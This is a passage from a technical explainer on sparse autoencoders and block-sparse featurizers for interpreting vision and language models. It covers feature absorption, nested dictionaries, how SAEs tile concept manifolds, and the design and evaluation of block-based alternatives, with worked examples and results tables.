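loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

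where x̂₁ uses only the first portion, x̂₂ uses the first two, and so on. Suppose the first portion contains the dog atom and the dalmatian atom comes later. If the dog atom fires on a dalmatian patch, the first reconstruction is (1, 0) and its squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. The full dictionary can reconstruct the patch exactly either way, so absorption now raises the total loss from 1 to 2.

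The nested loss protects a broad feature only if its atom comes in an earlier portion than the atoms that might absorb it. Two atoms in the same portion always appear in the same reconstructions, so the loss does nothing to keep them separate.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the sets of active atoms. Their SAE uses the whole dictionary at every level, but the number of atoms that may be active grows in powers of two, and atoms active at one level stay active at the next. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from all levels. The first few atoms are meant to capture coarse concepts, and later ones to add detail.

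Despite the shared name, this version could encourage absorption. At a level that allows one atom, the faithful dictionary reconstructs a dalmatian with an error of 1, while the absorbing dictionary has no error. At the next level both reconstruct it exactly, so the absorbing dictionary has the lower total error.

Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluate their SAE mainly on reconstruction and sparsity. These are their ImageNet results with eight times as many atoms as the CLIP embedding has numbers. The two hierarchical versions differ in whether the loss gives extra weight to the sparser levels:

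| SAE | Atoms active | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 35% | 0.4% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 5% | 17.2% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Hierarchical, extra weight on sparser levels | 17% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 25% | 0.2% |

The hierarchical SAEs offer good compromises between ReLU and TopK, and they had at most 22 dead atoms in training, compared with about 300 for TopK. But 17% of a dictionary eight times as wide as the embedding is about 1.4 active atoms per embedding dimension, which is hard to call sparse. The TopK percentages are puzzling. The smallest dictionary has 4,096 atoms, so k = 64 should activate at most 1.6% of them, unless the codes were computed differently at test time. If the true figures are lower, the TopK SAEs compare better than they do in the table.

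In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured absorption in Matryoshka, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small. For ten families of concepts, such as colours and animals, they estimated how much other atoms stand in for the family's main atoms. The average was 46.4% for Matryoshka, 52.7% for TopK and 55.2% for BatchTopK. The TopK figure had a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs, so only the comparison between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is informative. But on the first-letter test, BatchTopK had the least complete absorption. Nesting seems to reduce absorption somewhat for at least some concepts, but it does not come close to removing it.

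Klotz and colleagues also found mixed results in vision. On COCO, the Matryoshka SAE was the only design whose groups kept their response to edits in the largest dictionaries, which fits the idea that nesting preserves broad atoms. However, it scored lower overall than the other designs.

### Atoms on a circle

Nesting helps with categories and subcategories, but an edge at 20 degrees isn't a subcategory of anything. Take the earlier example of orientations on a circle in activation space, and let the circle have radius 1. If an SAE has N evenly spaced atoms in the circle's plane and can use only one at a time, with a positive coefficient, the worst activation lies halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/N from each. The best coefficient is cos(π/N), which leaves a relative squared error of

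sin²(π/N)

With four atoms, the worst error is 50%. Getting it below 10% takes 10 atoms, and getting it below 1% takes 32. Each tenfold reduction needs about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many atoms. Training minimises the average error, which is roughly a third of the worst, so 6 atoms are enough for an average error of 10% and 19 are enough for 1%.

If two atoms may be active, the four atoms along the positive and negative axes are enough, as before. For example, an activation at 30 degrees gets the code (0.87, 0.5, 0, 0). The encoder can use the same four directions with no biases, because the inner products with the axes are the right coefficients and the ReLU removes the negative ones.

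Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the four-atom solution capture, because a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole circle. They distinguish it from two forms of tiling:

- **Shattering** gives each region its own atom, as with the 10 or 32 atoms above. Atoms from different regions rarely fire together.
- **Dilution** covers each region with several overlapping atoms. For example, an SAE might have 60 atoms around the circle and use the nearest ten for each orientation. Neighbouring orientations then share most of their active atoms, but no small group accounts for the circle.

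The sparsity limit k helps determine which solution the SAE learns. Suppose a patch has an edge orientation, a hue and a lighting direction, each represented on a circle in a separate plane. With k = 6, the SAE can use two atoms per circle and reconstruct every such patch from a dictionary of 12 atoms. With k = 3, it can use only one atom per circle, so it needs 30 atoms in total to keep the worst error below 10%.

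An L1 penalty favours tiling for a different reason. Reconstructing a point at 45 degrees takes two axis atoms with coefficients of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. An extra atom at 45 degrees reconstructs the same point with a coefficient of 1. Adding atoms between the existing ones therefore lowers the penalty, even though the original four already reconstruct the circle.

Tiles can also score better on the usual tests. An atom that covers 36 degrees fires on similar edges, while an axis atom fires over half the circle, so the tiles could well get higher MonoSemanticity scores. But we would have to find all ten tiles and put them in order before we could see that orientation is a single continuous property.

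### The capture theorem and its conditions

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the circle to concept manifolds, the curves or surfaces along which a concept varies. In their model, the additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

where each term is a point on one of the few manifolds present in the input. If every manifold is a ray, each term is a direction times a strength, and the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks satisfy this model exactly. They use it to make "capture" precise.

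A manifold's own dimension can differ from the number of dimensions it occupies, q. A circle needs one coordinate but lies in a plane, so q = 2. The theorem says that atoms capture a manifold, up to an error proportional to the SAE's reconstruction error, if

- the dictionary contains q atoms that span the manifold's subspace, and
- the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2q − 1).

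The first condition assumes that training has already found the right atoms, which is the step we most want the theorem to explain. The second is the same coherence bound for sparse recovery, applied to one manifold. For a circle, it requires cosines below 1/3, but the coherences of Fel and colleagues' SAEs on DINOv2 were all well above that.

The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, whose coefficients can be negative, so two atoms can capture a circle. A standard SAE has no negative coefficients, so it needs opposite atoms, such as the four along the positive and negative axes. Opposite atoms have an absolute cosine of 1, so the simplest dictionary that lets a standard SAE capture a circle fails the theorem's second condition. The theorem shows that capture is possible for a sparse code, but it gives little indication of when an SAE achieves it.

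### A test with 48 manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues therefore tested trained SAEs on synthetic data. They made six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed each version in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training activations was the sum of points from four of these manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and values of k from 3 to 25.

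The capture score compares a manifold's true contribution to the activation with the reconstruction from only the few atoms whose directions best fit that manifold. The score peaked near k = 4. At smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and larger k led to dilution, where the SAE used many redundant atoms for each point.

Four of these manifolds occupy 10.5 dimensions on average, so four active atoms usually can't reconstruct the activation exactly. The peak must therefore be the best available compromise, and it doesn't imply that k should equal the number of concepts present. The score also counts only about q atoms per manifold. For a circle centred on zero, two perpendicular atoms with positive coefficients reconstruct only a quarter of the circle exactly and leave half its variance unexplained. Bhalla and colleagues also report scores with up to two extra atoms, which is enough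 to reconstruct the whole circle.

The test was in some ways easy. The 48 manifolds occupy 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, although their random subspaces overlap. Giving every manifold a positive and a negative atom for each axis would take 252 of the 512 atoms. The SAEs with larger k had enough atoms, and could activate enough of them at once, to capture the manifolds. They still learned diluted representations, so allowing more active atoms is not enough for training to produce capture.

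### Evidence from a language model

Bhalla and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-8B as their real model, and have no corresponding results for a vision model. When they varied concepts such as temperature, colour, weekday and year in short sentences, the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along the temperature curve gradually changed which words the model predicted, so the model uses this structure.

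Bhalla and colleagues then examined five SAE designs, most of them with 64 to 256 active atoms per token. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when there were many more atoms than dimensions it occupies. Needing separate atoms for positive and negative directions could explain some of this, but for atoms along the axes it would at most double the count. Individual atoms also covered limited ranges. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds.

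The same experiments bear on whether disagreement between dictionaries is harmless. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement when they compared the atoms of different SAEs directly, but strong agreement when they compared how the SAEs' codes varied along one manifold. So the SAEs had divided the same structure in different ways, as in the example of two dictionaries for one circle. However, Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAE designs, not different random starts of the same design.

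InceptionV1's curve detectors tile orientation, but they are neurons, so we can't infer from them whether the features of an SAE trained on a vision transformer would do the same.

### Regrouping atoms after training

If an SAE has tiled a manifold, we could try to find the tiles afterwards and treat them as one unit. Bhalla and colleagues look for them by checking which atoms fire together. Searching for atoms with similar directions is unreliable, because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and axis atoms can be perpendicular.

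They record only whether each atom is active, with sᵢ = 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to fire together once we account for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Two atoms can also be correlated because both depend on a third, and the Ising model is meant to remove such indirect links.

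The signs of the couplings between atoms help identify how the SAE represents a manifold. Captured manifolds give mostly positive couplings, shattered ones mostly negative, and diluted ones a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues find groups of atoms by clustering those with strong couplings, regardless of sign, and checking that each group's codes vary along only a few dimensions.

The method worked on the synthetic data, most clearly for k between about 8 and 16. On Llama, they compared five ways of grouping the top three atoms for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and simple conditional co-activation separated the three concepts best, while cosine similarity and correlation did not recover them. This was a small test, with nine atoms from three unrelated concepts, and it is unclear how much the Ising model adds because simple co-activation did about as well. Applied to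 a whole SAE, the method recovered several known manifolds and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

A strong coupling doesn't prove that two atoms belong to one concept. Skis and snow appear together without a third atom having to explain why, so their atoms could have a positive coupling, just as two axes of a circle would. The number of pairs is also a difficulty, since a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround and say it's least reliable for diluted manifolds, the kind they mostly found in Llama.

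### How the number of atoms grows with dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the circle calculation to features with more dimensions. Suppose a feature occupies q dimensions and its activations have length t. If at most k atoms may be active for this feature, with k less than q, then reconstructing every activation to within a distance ε takes at least

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((q − k)/k)

atoms, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active atom the exponent is 1, which agrees with the exact result, since sin(π/N) ≈ π/N gives N ≈ πt/ε.

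With one active atom, the number of atoms needed grows exponentially with q. Cutting the squared error tenfold multiplies the bound by about 3 for q = 2, 10 for q = 3, 32 for q = 4 and 100 for q = 5. Adding a second active atom reduces the factor for q = 3 from 10 to about 1.8. Once the number of active atoms, k, reaches q, the bound no longer forces any splitting.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for real SAEs. It requires a small error for every activation, while training minimises the average error and can leave rare cases poorly reconstructed. It also assumes that the feature fills a whole sphere in its subspace. A helix occupies three dimensions but is a curve, so an SAE with one active atom at a time can tile it with a number of atoms that grows like t/ε rather than (t/ε)². Many of the concepts that motivate this work, such as weekdays and years, also form curves. For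 these, the exponential bound is too high, and the manifold's own dimension better predicts the number of tiles.

The assumption that k is less than q matters most. A TopK SAE with k = 64 has enough active atoms for a three-dimensional feature, unless the other features in the input use them up. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that training pushes SAEs towards one atom per feature anyway, but their proof covers only the L1 penalty. It generalises the 45-degree example. If the atoms are a perpendicular basis for the feature's subspace, adding an atom in between lowers the loss. L1 training therefore wouldn't settle on that basis, but it might still not end with one active atom per feature. The argument doesn't apply to TopK, which has no penalty on the size of the coefficients.

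For TopK, they instead ran an experiment on synthetic activations with known features, counting how many atoms accounted for 90% of the SAE's contribution to a feature's subspace. With 64 active atoms per activation, a 16-dimensional feature used 31.8 atoms, almost exactly the two per dimension we would expect from capture with positive and negative axes. With 32 active atoms, the count rose to 646.8 and the reconstruction got worse. A four-dimensional feature used about 8 atoms, also two per dimension, and stayed near that number when the number of active atoms was halved. Having too few active atoms therefore seems to break up high-dimensional features first, while lower-dimensional ones remain intact.

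## Replacing single directions with blocks of directions

SAEs tile features partly because they limit the number of active atoms, and a feature with several dimensions needs several atoms. In June 2026, *Structuring Sparsity* by Fel and colleagues proposed limiting the number of active features instead. Their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) group the atoms into G blocks of b atoms each and allow only k blocks to be active. Every coefficient in an active block can be nonzero.

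The decoder is still linear:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

Here D_g contains the b atoms of block g, one per row, and z_g contains their b coefficients. An active block can add any vector in the subspace that its atoms span, whereas a single active atom with a positive coefficient can only add a vector along a ray.

### From manifolds to a penalty on blocks

The argument for counting blocks has four premises:

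1. An activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds, as in the mixture model of Bhalla and colleagues.
2. Each manifold lies in a subspace of b dimensions, where b is much smaller than d.
3. Gaussian noise with variance σ² is added to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Each block is active with probability p, independently of the others. If it is active, its code is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R.

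Statisticians call the fourth premise a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the probability that a code is exactly zero, and the slab is the flat distribution over the ball.

Fel and colleagues prove that, for a given dictionary, the most probable code then minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

with λ = σ² ln(V(1 − p)/p), where V is the volume of the ball. The Gaussian noise produces the squared error. In the logarithm of the prior, an inactive block contributes ln(1 − p) and an active one contributes ln p − ln V, wherever its code lies in the ball. Switching on a block therefore has a fixed cost, and the coefficients inside it cost nothing extra.

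With σ² = 0.1, p = 0.01 and R = 3, λ is 0.64 for b = 1, 0.79 for b = 2 and 0.93 for b = 3. A block has to reduce the squared error by at least 2λ to be worth activating, so a larger block has to account for more of the activation. This depends on R, although Fel and colleagues present it as a general property. With R = 0.5, both the volume and λ shrink as b grows.

The value of λ also depends on the units of the activations, because the proof compares the probability that a block is off with a probability density, which changes when we rescale the activations. The form of the penalty is more informative than its size, and in practice researchers choose k directly. The form also depends on the slab. A Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared coefficients of active blocks, and a prior that decays exponentially with the norm of the code penalises the norm instead of the count, but both still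 treat each block as a unit.

Fel and colleagues, like Bhalla and colleagues, treat the first premise as a hypothesis. The second premise is stronger than saying that a concept has few degrees of freedom, because a curve needs only one coordinate but can wind through many dimensions. Fel and colleagues expect it to hold because active subspaces can stay fully separate only if their dimensions add up to at most d. With 64 active blocks and 768 dimensions, each block can have 12 dimensions, and larger subspaces would interfere with one another. This is plausible, but it isn't a reason for every concept to have the same b.

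The prior is chosen for mathematical convenience. It treats concepts as independent, but images that contain skis usually contain snow too. The flat slab also does not reflect the shape of the manifold. If a concept forms a circle, the prior makes a code at the centre at least as likely as one on the circle. A BSF therefore searches for subspaces, and the researcher has to find any manifold in the codes afterwards.

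Synthetic experiments test whether a BSF recovers the manifolds if the first two premises hold. They can't test the premises themselves, because the data satisfy them by construction. The number of dimensions that blocks use on DINOv3 is indirect evidence for the second premise. The proof takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't show that training will find the right subspaces. With b = 1, the same proof leads to ordinary sparse coding, so the case for blocks depends on concepts occupying more than one dimension.

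### Why only the norm decides

A circle in a plane doesn't determine which two perpendicular directions should be the axes. Suppose a block has the code (3, 4). If we rotate its axes so that the first one points along the block's contribution, the code becomes (5, 0), but the contribution doesn't change. An L1 penalty is 7 for the first code and 5 for the second. The L2 norm is 5 for both, since √(3² + 4²) = 5.

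A rotation can turn any code into any other code with the same norm. A penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes can therefore depend only on the norm, ‖z_g‖, which BSFs use to select blocks.

Suppose a model can keep only one of two blocks, with codes (3, 4) and (4.5, 0). Block selection keeps the first because its norm is 5 and the second's is 4.5, whereas selecting the largest single coefficient would keep the second. If all four atoms have length 1 and are at right angles, keeping the first block also gives a lower squared reconstruction error, 20.25 compared with 25.

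An SAE that may use any two of the same four atoms has an even lower error, 9, because it keeps the coefficients 4.5 and 4. But it represents the first feature as (0, 4), at an angle of 90 degrees instead of 53. If the angle encodes the orientation of an edge, the SAE has lost that orientation.

Selecting whole blocks can make reconstruction worse when methods are compared at an equal number of coefficients, but blocks have an advantage at an equal number of active units because each block contains b coefficients. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies BSFs to models that control robots, therefore states which of the two numbers it matches in each comparison. It also explains why a block is switched as a whole: if its coefficients could switch separately, the norm would no longer measure the presence of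 one feature, and the block would amount to b separate atoms.

### Codes with both signs

BSFs have no ReLU, so their coefficients can be negative. With a ReLU, a two-atom block could not represent a full circle centred on zero, for the same reason that two atoms of a standard SAE can't. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post about the method, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that removing the ReLU mattered in every variant they built.

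The SAE used for comparison is a BSF with b = 1, which keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their signs. Its codes are therefore signed, like those of the blocks, which makes the comparison fairer. But the results don't necessarily carry over to the SAEs in most vision studies, which have positive codes.

### Three designs

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, as it is for single atoms. Fel and colleagues offer three approximations, which share the linear decoder but compute the code differently:

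| Design | Code | Encoder | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Π_k(xW + β) | Separate from the dictionary | k |
| Grassmannian | Π_k(γxDᵀ) | Transposed dictionary, times γ | k |
| Group Lasso | sh_θ(xW + β) | Separate from the dictionary | Varies by activation |

The operator Π_k keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The soft threshold sh_θ shortens every block's code and sets the shortest ones to zero.

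The **vanilla** variant is the closest to a TopK SAE. It has a separate encoder matrix W, and its main loss includes only reconstruction error. Doubling a block's codes while halving its atoms would leave the reconstruction unchanged but make the block more likely to be among the top k. To limit this, Fel and colleagues require the squared entries of each D_g to add up to at most 1. W starts training as a rescaled transpose of D, which they say prevents most dead blocks.

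The limit allows atoms in the same block to have different lengths. Suppose two blocks each have one atom of length 0.99 and a perpendicular one of length 0.1. A code of (0, 5) in the first block adds a vector of length 0.5 to the reconstruction, while a code of (4, 0) in the second adds one of length 3.96. Selection by norm still picks the first block, because its code has norm 5 and the second block's code has norm 4.

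The robot study uses the Vanilla design but scores each block by the norm of its code times the overall size of its atoms, ‖D_g‖, and keeps the highest scores across a batch, as in BatchTopK. This corrects for differences in atom size between blocks, but it doesn't change the order in the example because both blocks have the same overall size. Ranking blocks by the length of z_gD_g, the vector each block adds to the reconstruction, would avoid the problem.

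The **Grassmannian** autoencoder is named after the mathematical space in which every point is a subspace of a given dimension. The atoms in a block all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the norm of a block's code equals the length of the block's contribution to the reconstruction. The encoder uses the dictionary's atoms instead of a matrix of its own. It takes the inner products of x with the atoms and multiplies them by one learned positive number, γ, to make up for energy lost by tying the encoder to the dictionary.

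These inner products are the coordinates of x's projection onto the block's subspace. The Grassmannian BSF therefore selects the k subspaces where x's projection is longest. For a single active block with γ = 1, this is the best possible choice. With several active blocks, the encoder can double count where their subspaces overlap, as a one-pass SAE encoder can. It can't learn to correct this separately from the dictionary, and γ rescales every block by the same factor.

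Gradient steps gradually move the atoms of a block away from right angles, so training has to make them orthogonal again with a QR decomposition. Fel and colleagues found that doing this every 20 steps was enough. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) study a version without γ, in which the atoms are the only parameters.

**Group Lasso.** This design has a learned threshold θ_g for each block and computes

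sh_θ(z)_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖z_g‖, 0) × z_g

With a soft threshold of 2, the blocks with codes (3, 4) and (4.5, 0) from the earlier example both remain active. The first code has a norm of 5, so the soft threshold multiplies it by 0.6, which gives (1.8, 2.4), with a norm of 3. It multiplies the second by about 0.56, which gives (2.5, 0), with a norm of 2.5. A threshold between 4.5 and 5 would keep only the first block active.

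The soft threshold leaves the angle of the first code at 53 degrees. Subtracting 2 from each coefficient separately would change the code to (1, 2), at 63 degrees. Thresholding the norm therefore weakens the feature without changing its position. However, it makes the feature's contribution too small, as an L1 penalty does in an SAE.

The loss includes a penalty, λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …). Fel and colleagues apply it only while the number of active blocks is above a target, because tuning λ alone gave them less control over sparsity. They describe this as a practical device that needs a more principled replacement. The number of active blocks still varies, so they compare this design with the others at the same average number of active blocks.

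All three designs train with Adam on batches of 8,192 activations. The learning rate warms up for 2,000 steps and falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ over the run. The designs also share an auxiliary loss, weighted by 1/k, in which the k blocks ranked just below the selected ones are trained to reconstruct the remaining error. Unlike the version that Gao and colleagues designed for SAEs, which picks dead atoms, this loss does nothing for a dead block that always ranks far down the list.

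None of the designs is guaranteed to select the right blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a result for a greedy method, block orthogonal matching pursuit. It finds the active blocks exactly if there is no noise, the atoms in each block are orthonormal, and k is below ½(1 + 1/μ), which is also the coherence bound for single atoms. Here k is the number of active blocks, and μ is the largest cosine between any direction in one block's subspace and any direction in another's. If μ is 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five blocks, or 15 coefficients with b = 3. But μ is harder to keep small for subspaces than for atoms, because it is the maximum over every direction they contain. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a BSF's encoder, which selects all its blocks in a single pass.

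### How to read a block

The norm of a block's code indicates how strongly the concept is present. We can draw it as a heatmap over an image's patches, just like the coefficient of an SAE atom.

The code also gives a position within the block, but its individual coefficients are hard to interpret because the axes are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues therefore collect the contributions z_gD_g from all tokens on which the block is active and apply principal component analysis. The new coordinates are

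u_g = z_gD_gV_gᵀ

where the rows of V_g are the principal directions, ordered by how much of the contributions they account for. They show the first three coordinates as the red, green and blue of each patch, so patches of the same hue are at similar positions in the block.

For example, suppose a block with two orthonormal atoms is active on three patches, with these codes:

| Code | Norm | First principal coordinate | Second principal coordinate |
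|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 4.95 | 0.71 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 4.95 | −0.71 |
| (5, 5) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 |

The first two patches can be told apart by their second coordinate but not by their norm. The first coordinate gives almost the same information as the norm. This will often happen when all of a block's codes point in similar directions, because the formula doesn't subtract their mean. Part of the colour in such a picture then shows strength rather than position. Colours also can't be compared between blocks, since each block has its own principal directions.

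Fel and colleagues describe a DINOv3 block that is active on arches in both viaducts and churches. In the visualisation, the colour changes smoothly from red at the bottom of an arch to green at the top. An SAE atom in the same subspace would have only one coefficient per patch, so it would reduce this range to one line.

Another way to explore a block is to choose points along a path through its contributions and generate an image for each. Fel and colleagues optimise the pixels until the model's activation matches the chosen point. In one block, the images change gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. The researchers also show real patches from the same regions, which helps to check that the synthetic images aren't misleading.

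Using a block's norm to judge whether its feature is present can fail when the feature's manifold passes near zero. If a block represented colour as a disc with grey at its centre, a grey patch would have a code close to zero, so the colour feature would seem absent. Top-k selection would probably drop the block as well. A position within a block can also be hard to interpret. Dalili and Mahdavi note that learning a subspace doesn't automatically produce interpretable coordinates inside it, and that they still rely largely on manual inspection.

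### Where block sparsity comes from

Fel and colleagues present block sparsity as an old idea in a new setting. In statistics, Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced the group lasso in 2006 for regressions whose variables come in groups. For instance, if several columns together encode a person's blood type, it makes more sense to keep or drop them all than to keep only one. The group lasso penalty adds up the norms of the groups' coefficients, as in the Group Lasso BSF. By 2009 Yonina Eldar and Helmut Bölcskei were studying how to recover block-sparse signals, and others extended the approach to overlapping groups and trees.

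A similar precedent in vision science is independent subspace analysis, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000. It learns groups of filters and combines each group's outputs into one energy, the sum of their squares, so the outputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an energy of 25. Combining the outputs this way makes the response insensitive to the phase of an edge, much like complex cells in the visual cortex, which signal that an edge is present but not exactly where it falls. A BSF uses the same kind of norm to select a block, but it also keeps the coordinates that independent subspace analysis discards.

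Fel and colleagues credit Johanna Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) with the first interpretability method that treats a concept as truly multi-dimensional. That method assigns each token to exactly one subspace, so a patch that shows a striped ear in shadow would have to count as only one of ear, stripes or shadow. A BSF can activate a block for each and add their contributions.

Many methods for clustering subspaces have the same restriction. Manifold learning has a related restriction, because it usually recovers a single manifold from the data. If each patch had an orientation, represented by a point on one circle, and a hue, represented by a point on another circle in a separate plane, the sums of these points would form a torus. A manifold learning method could recover the torus without separating it into the two circles.

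### Learning how many dimensions a block needs

BSFs give every block the same size, although one concept may need a single dimension and another three. Dalili and Mahdavi try to learn the number in their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), which they developed separately for language models. SASA encodes and selects blocks in nearly the same way as a Vanilla BSF, but adds a penalty:

loss = average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W₁D₁‖\* + ‖W₂D₂‖\* + …)

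W_g is block g's part of the encoder, so W_gD_g is the linear map from an activation to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖\*, is the sum of the map's singular values, which measure how strongly the map acts along each of its independent directions. The penalty pushes weak directions towards zero, so a block can use fewer dimensions than the block size b.

The penalty also discourages two blocks from sharing a feature. Suppose a feature fills a sphere in q dimensions, only one block may be active at a time, and two blocks each handle half of the sphere. Each half varies in all q dimensions, so each block needs a map that covers all of them, and the loss includes the penalty twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if λ is positive but below t²/q, where t is the sphere's radius, every global minimum assigns almost all of the sphere to one block that spans the feature. Without the penalty,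 two blocks that both span the feature would reconstruct it perfectly however they divided it, so reconstruction error alone does not favor one block over two in a Vanilla BSF in this case.

The penalty that provides this guarantee also shrinks the reconstruction. With q = 2, t = 1 and λ = 0.1, the best block reconstructs each activation at only 90% of its length. The proof covers only a single feature, distributed uniformly over its sphere. Dalili and Mahdavi leave open whether the encoder selects the right blocks when several features are present, as in any real activation.

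In practice, the number of dimensions adapts only partly. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, where 1 would be ideal. Blocks that matched eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9, so the penalty didn't remove dimensions that those features needed.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 blocks of six atoms, of which 20 blocks were active for each token. The SAEs had the same total number of atoms and a target of 120 active ones:

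| Measure on GPT-2 Small | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying family members | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Autointerpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Identifying a family member means, for example, using the code to tell which weekday a text mentions. SASA was much better at this, though its blocks were slightly harder to describe in words, perhaps because each one covers several related meanings.

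The result for concept families depends partly on how the test counts absorption. It scores a SASA block as a whole, so the block's six atoms can share a family without counting as absorption, whereas SAE atoms that share a family do count. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks to two atoms, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE. The first-letter test scores individual coefficients for every method, and absorption there rose only to 13.9% with two-atom blocks. The first-letter result is therefore stronger evidence for SASA, but it doesn't isolate the effect of blocks, because SASA also had normalised inputs and a learning-rate warm-up, which the SAEs lacked.

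A dictionary can also have blocks of different sizes from the start. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on synthetic data with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. Ordinary top-k selection chose the three-dimensional blocks too often, and they ended up representing features that needed only one dimension. It favors larger blocks because the length of an activation's projection onto a random b-dimensional subspace grows roughly with √b, so a three-dimensional block scores about 1.7 times as high as a one-dimensional block on content unrelated to either.

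Dividing each norm by √b caused the opposite problem. A three-dimensional code of length 5 then scores 2.9, while a one-dimensional block scores up to 5 when the activation lies along its atom. Subtracting a penalty proportional to b from each norm and replacing top-k with a JumpReLU also failed. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that matching each feature to a block of the right size would give a lower loss than equal blocks, but training never reached that arrangement. A feature settles in a block within the first few passes over the data, and moving it to another would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

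## Whether one block holds one concept

A block can hold a whole concept, but training may split the concept across several blocks or put several concepts in one block. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing the true features, so the clearest tests use synthetic data.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues built a dataset with 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are line segments, which a single direction can represent. The rest are circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each feature lies in its own randomly oriented subspace. The dimensions of these subspaces add up to about 237, so the subspaces have to overlap. Each of the 300,000 training activations is a noiseless sum of points from four features.

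To score a BSF, they match each feature to the block whose activity best predicts the feature's presence. They then take the activations that contain the feature and compare the block's contribution, m̂, with the true one, m:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m̄ is the average true contribution. The three BSF designs had mean scores between 0.93 and 0.97. A least-squares fit that uses the true active subspaces, called the oracle, reached about 0.99.

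A TopK SAE reached only about 0.53, although the scoring was fairly generous to it. For each feature, Fel and colleagues counted as many atoms as the feature has dimensions. The SAE's coefficients could also be negative, so two perpendicular atoms could have captured a circle. The SAE probably did poorly on some segments as well as on the curved features, even though segments fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly. If it had recovered every segment perfectly, the curved features would have to average only 0.06 for the overall average to be 0.53, and that seems too low.

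Each method ran with its best settings from a sweep. The Vanilla BSF used 256 blocks of four atoms with k = 4. That k matches the true number of features in each activation, but nobody knows the right k for a real model.

### Rectified codes and mixtures

Results on the same dataset show that giving a unit several dimensions isn't enough by itself. Fel and colleagues tested two other methods with such units, and SMixAE scored about 0.71 and MFA about 0.38.

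SMixAE (Francel, 2026) applies a linear map and then a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values towards zero. It splits the result into groups called experts, compresses each group to a few numbers, and keeps the groups with the largest norms across a batch. Fel and colleagues attribute its low score to the LeakyReLU, since a circle centred on zero needs negative values as much as positive ones. They removed the LeakyReLU and selected groups separately for each activation, which raised the score to about 0.85. They made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each helped.

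MFA, a mixture of factor analysers from Shafran and colleagues (2026), assumes that each activation comes from one subspace. When several subspaces fit, it averages their reconstructions with weights that sum to 1. These weights express uncertainty about which subspace is responsible, so they can't represent several features being present at once.

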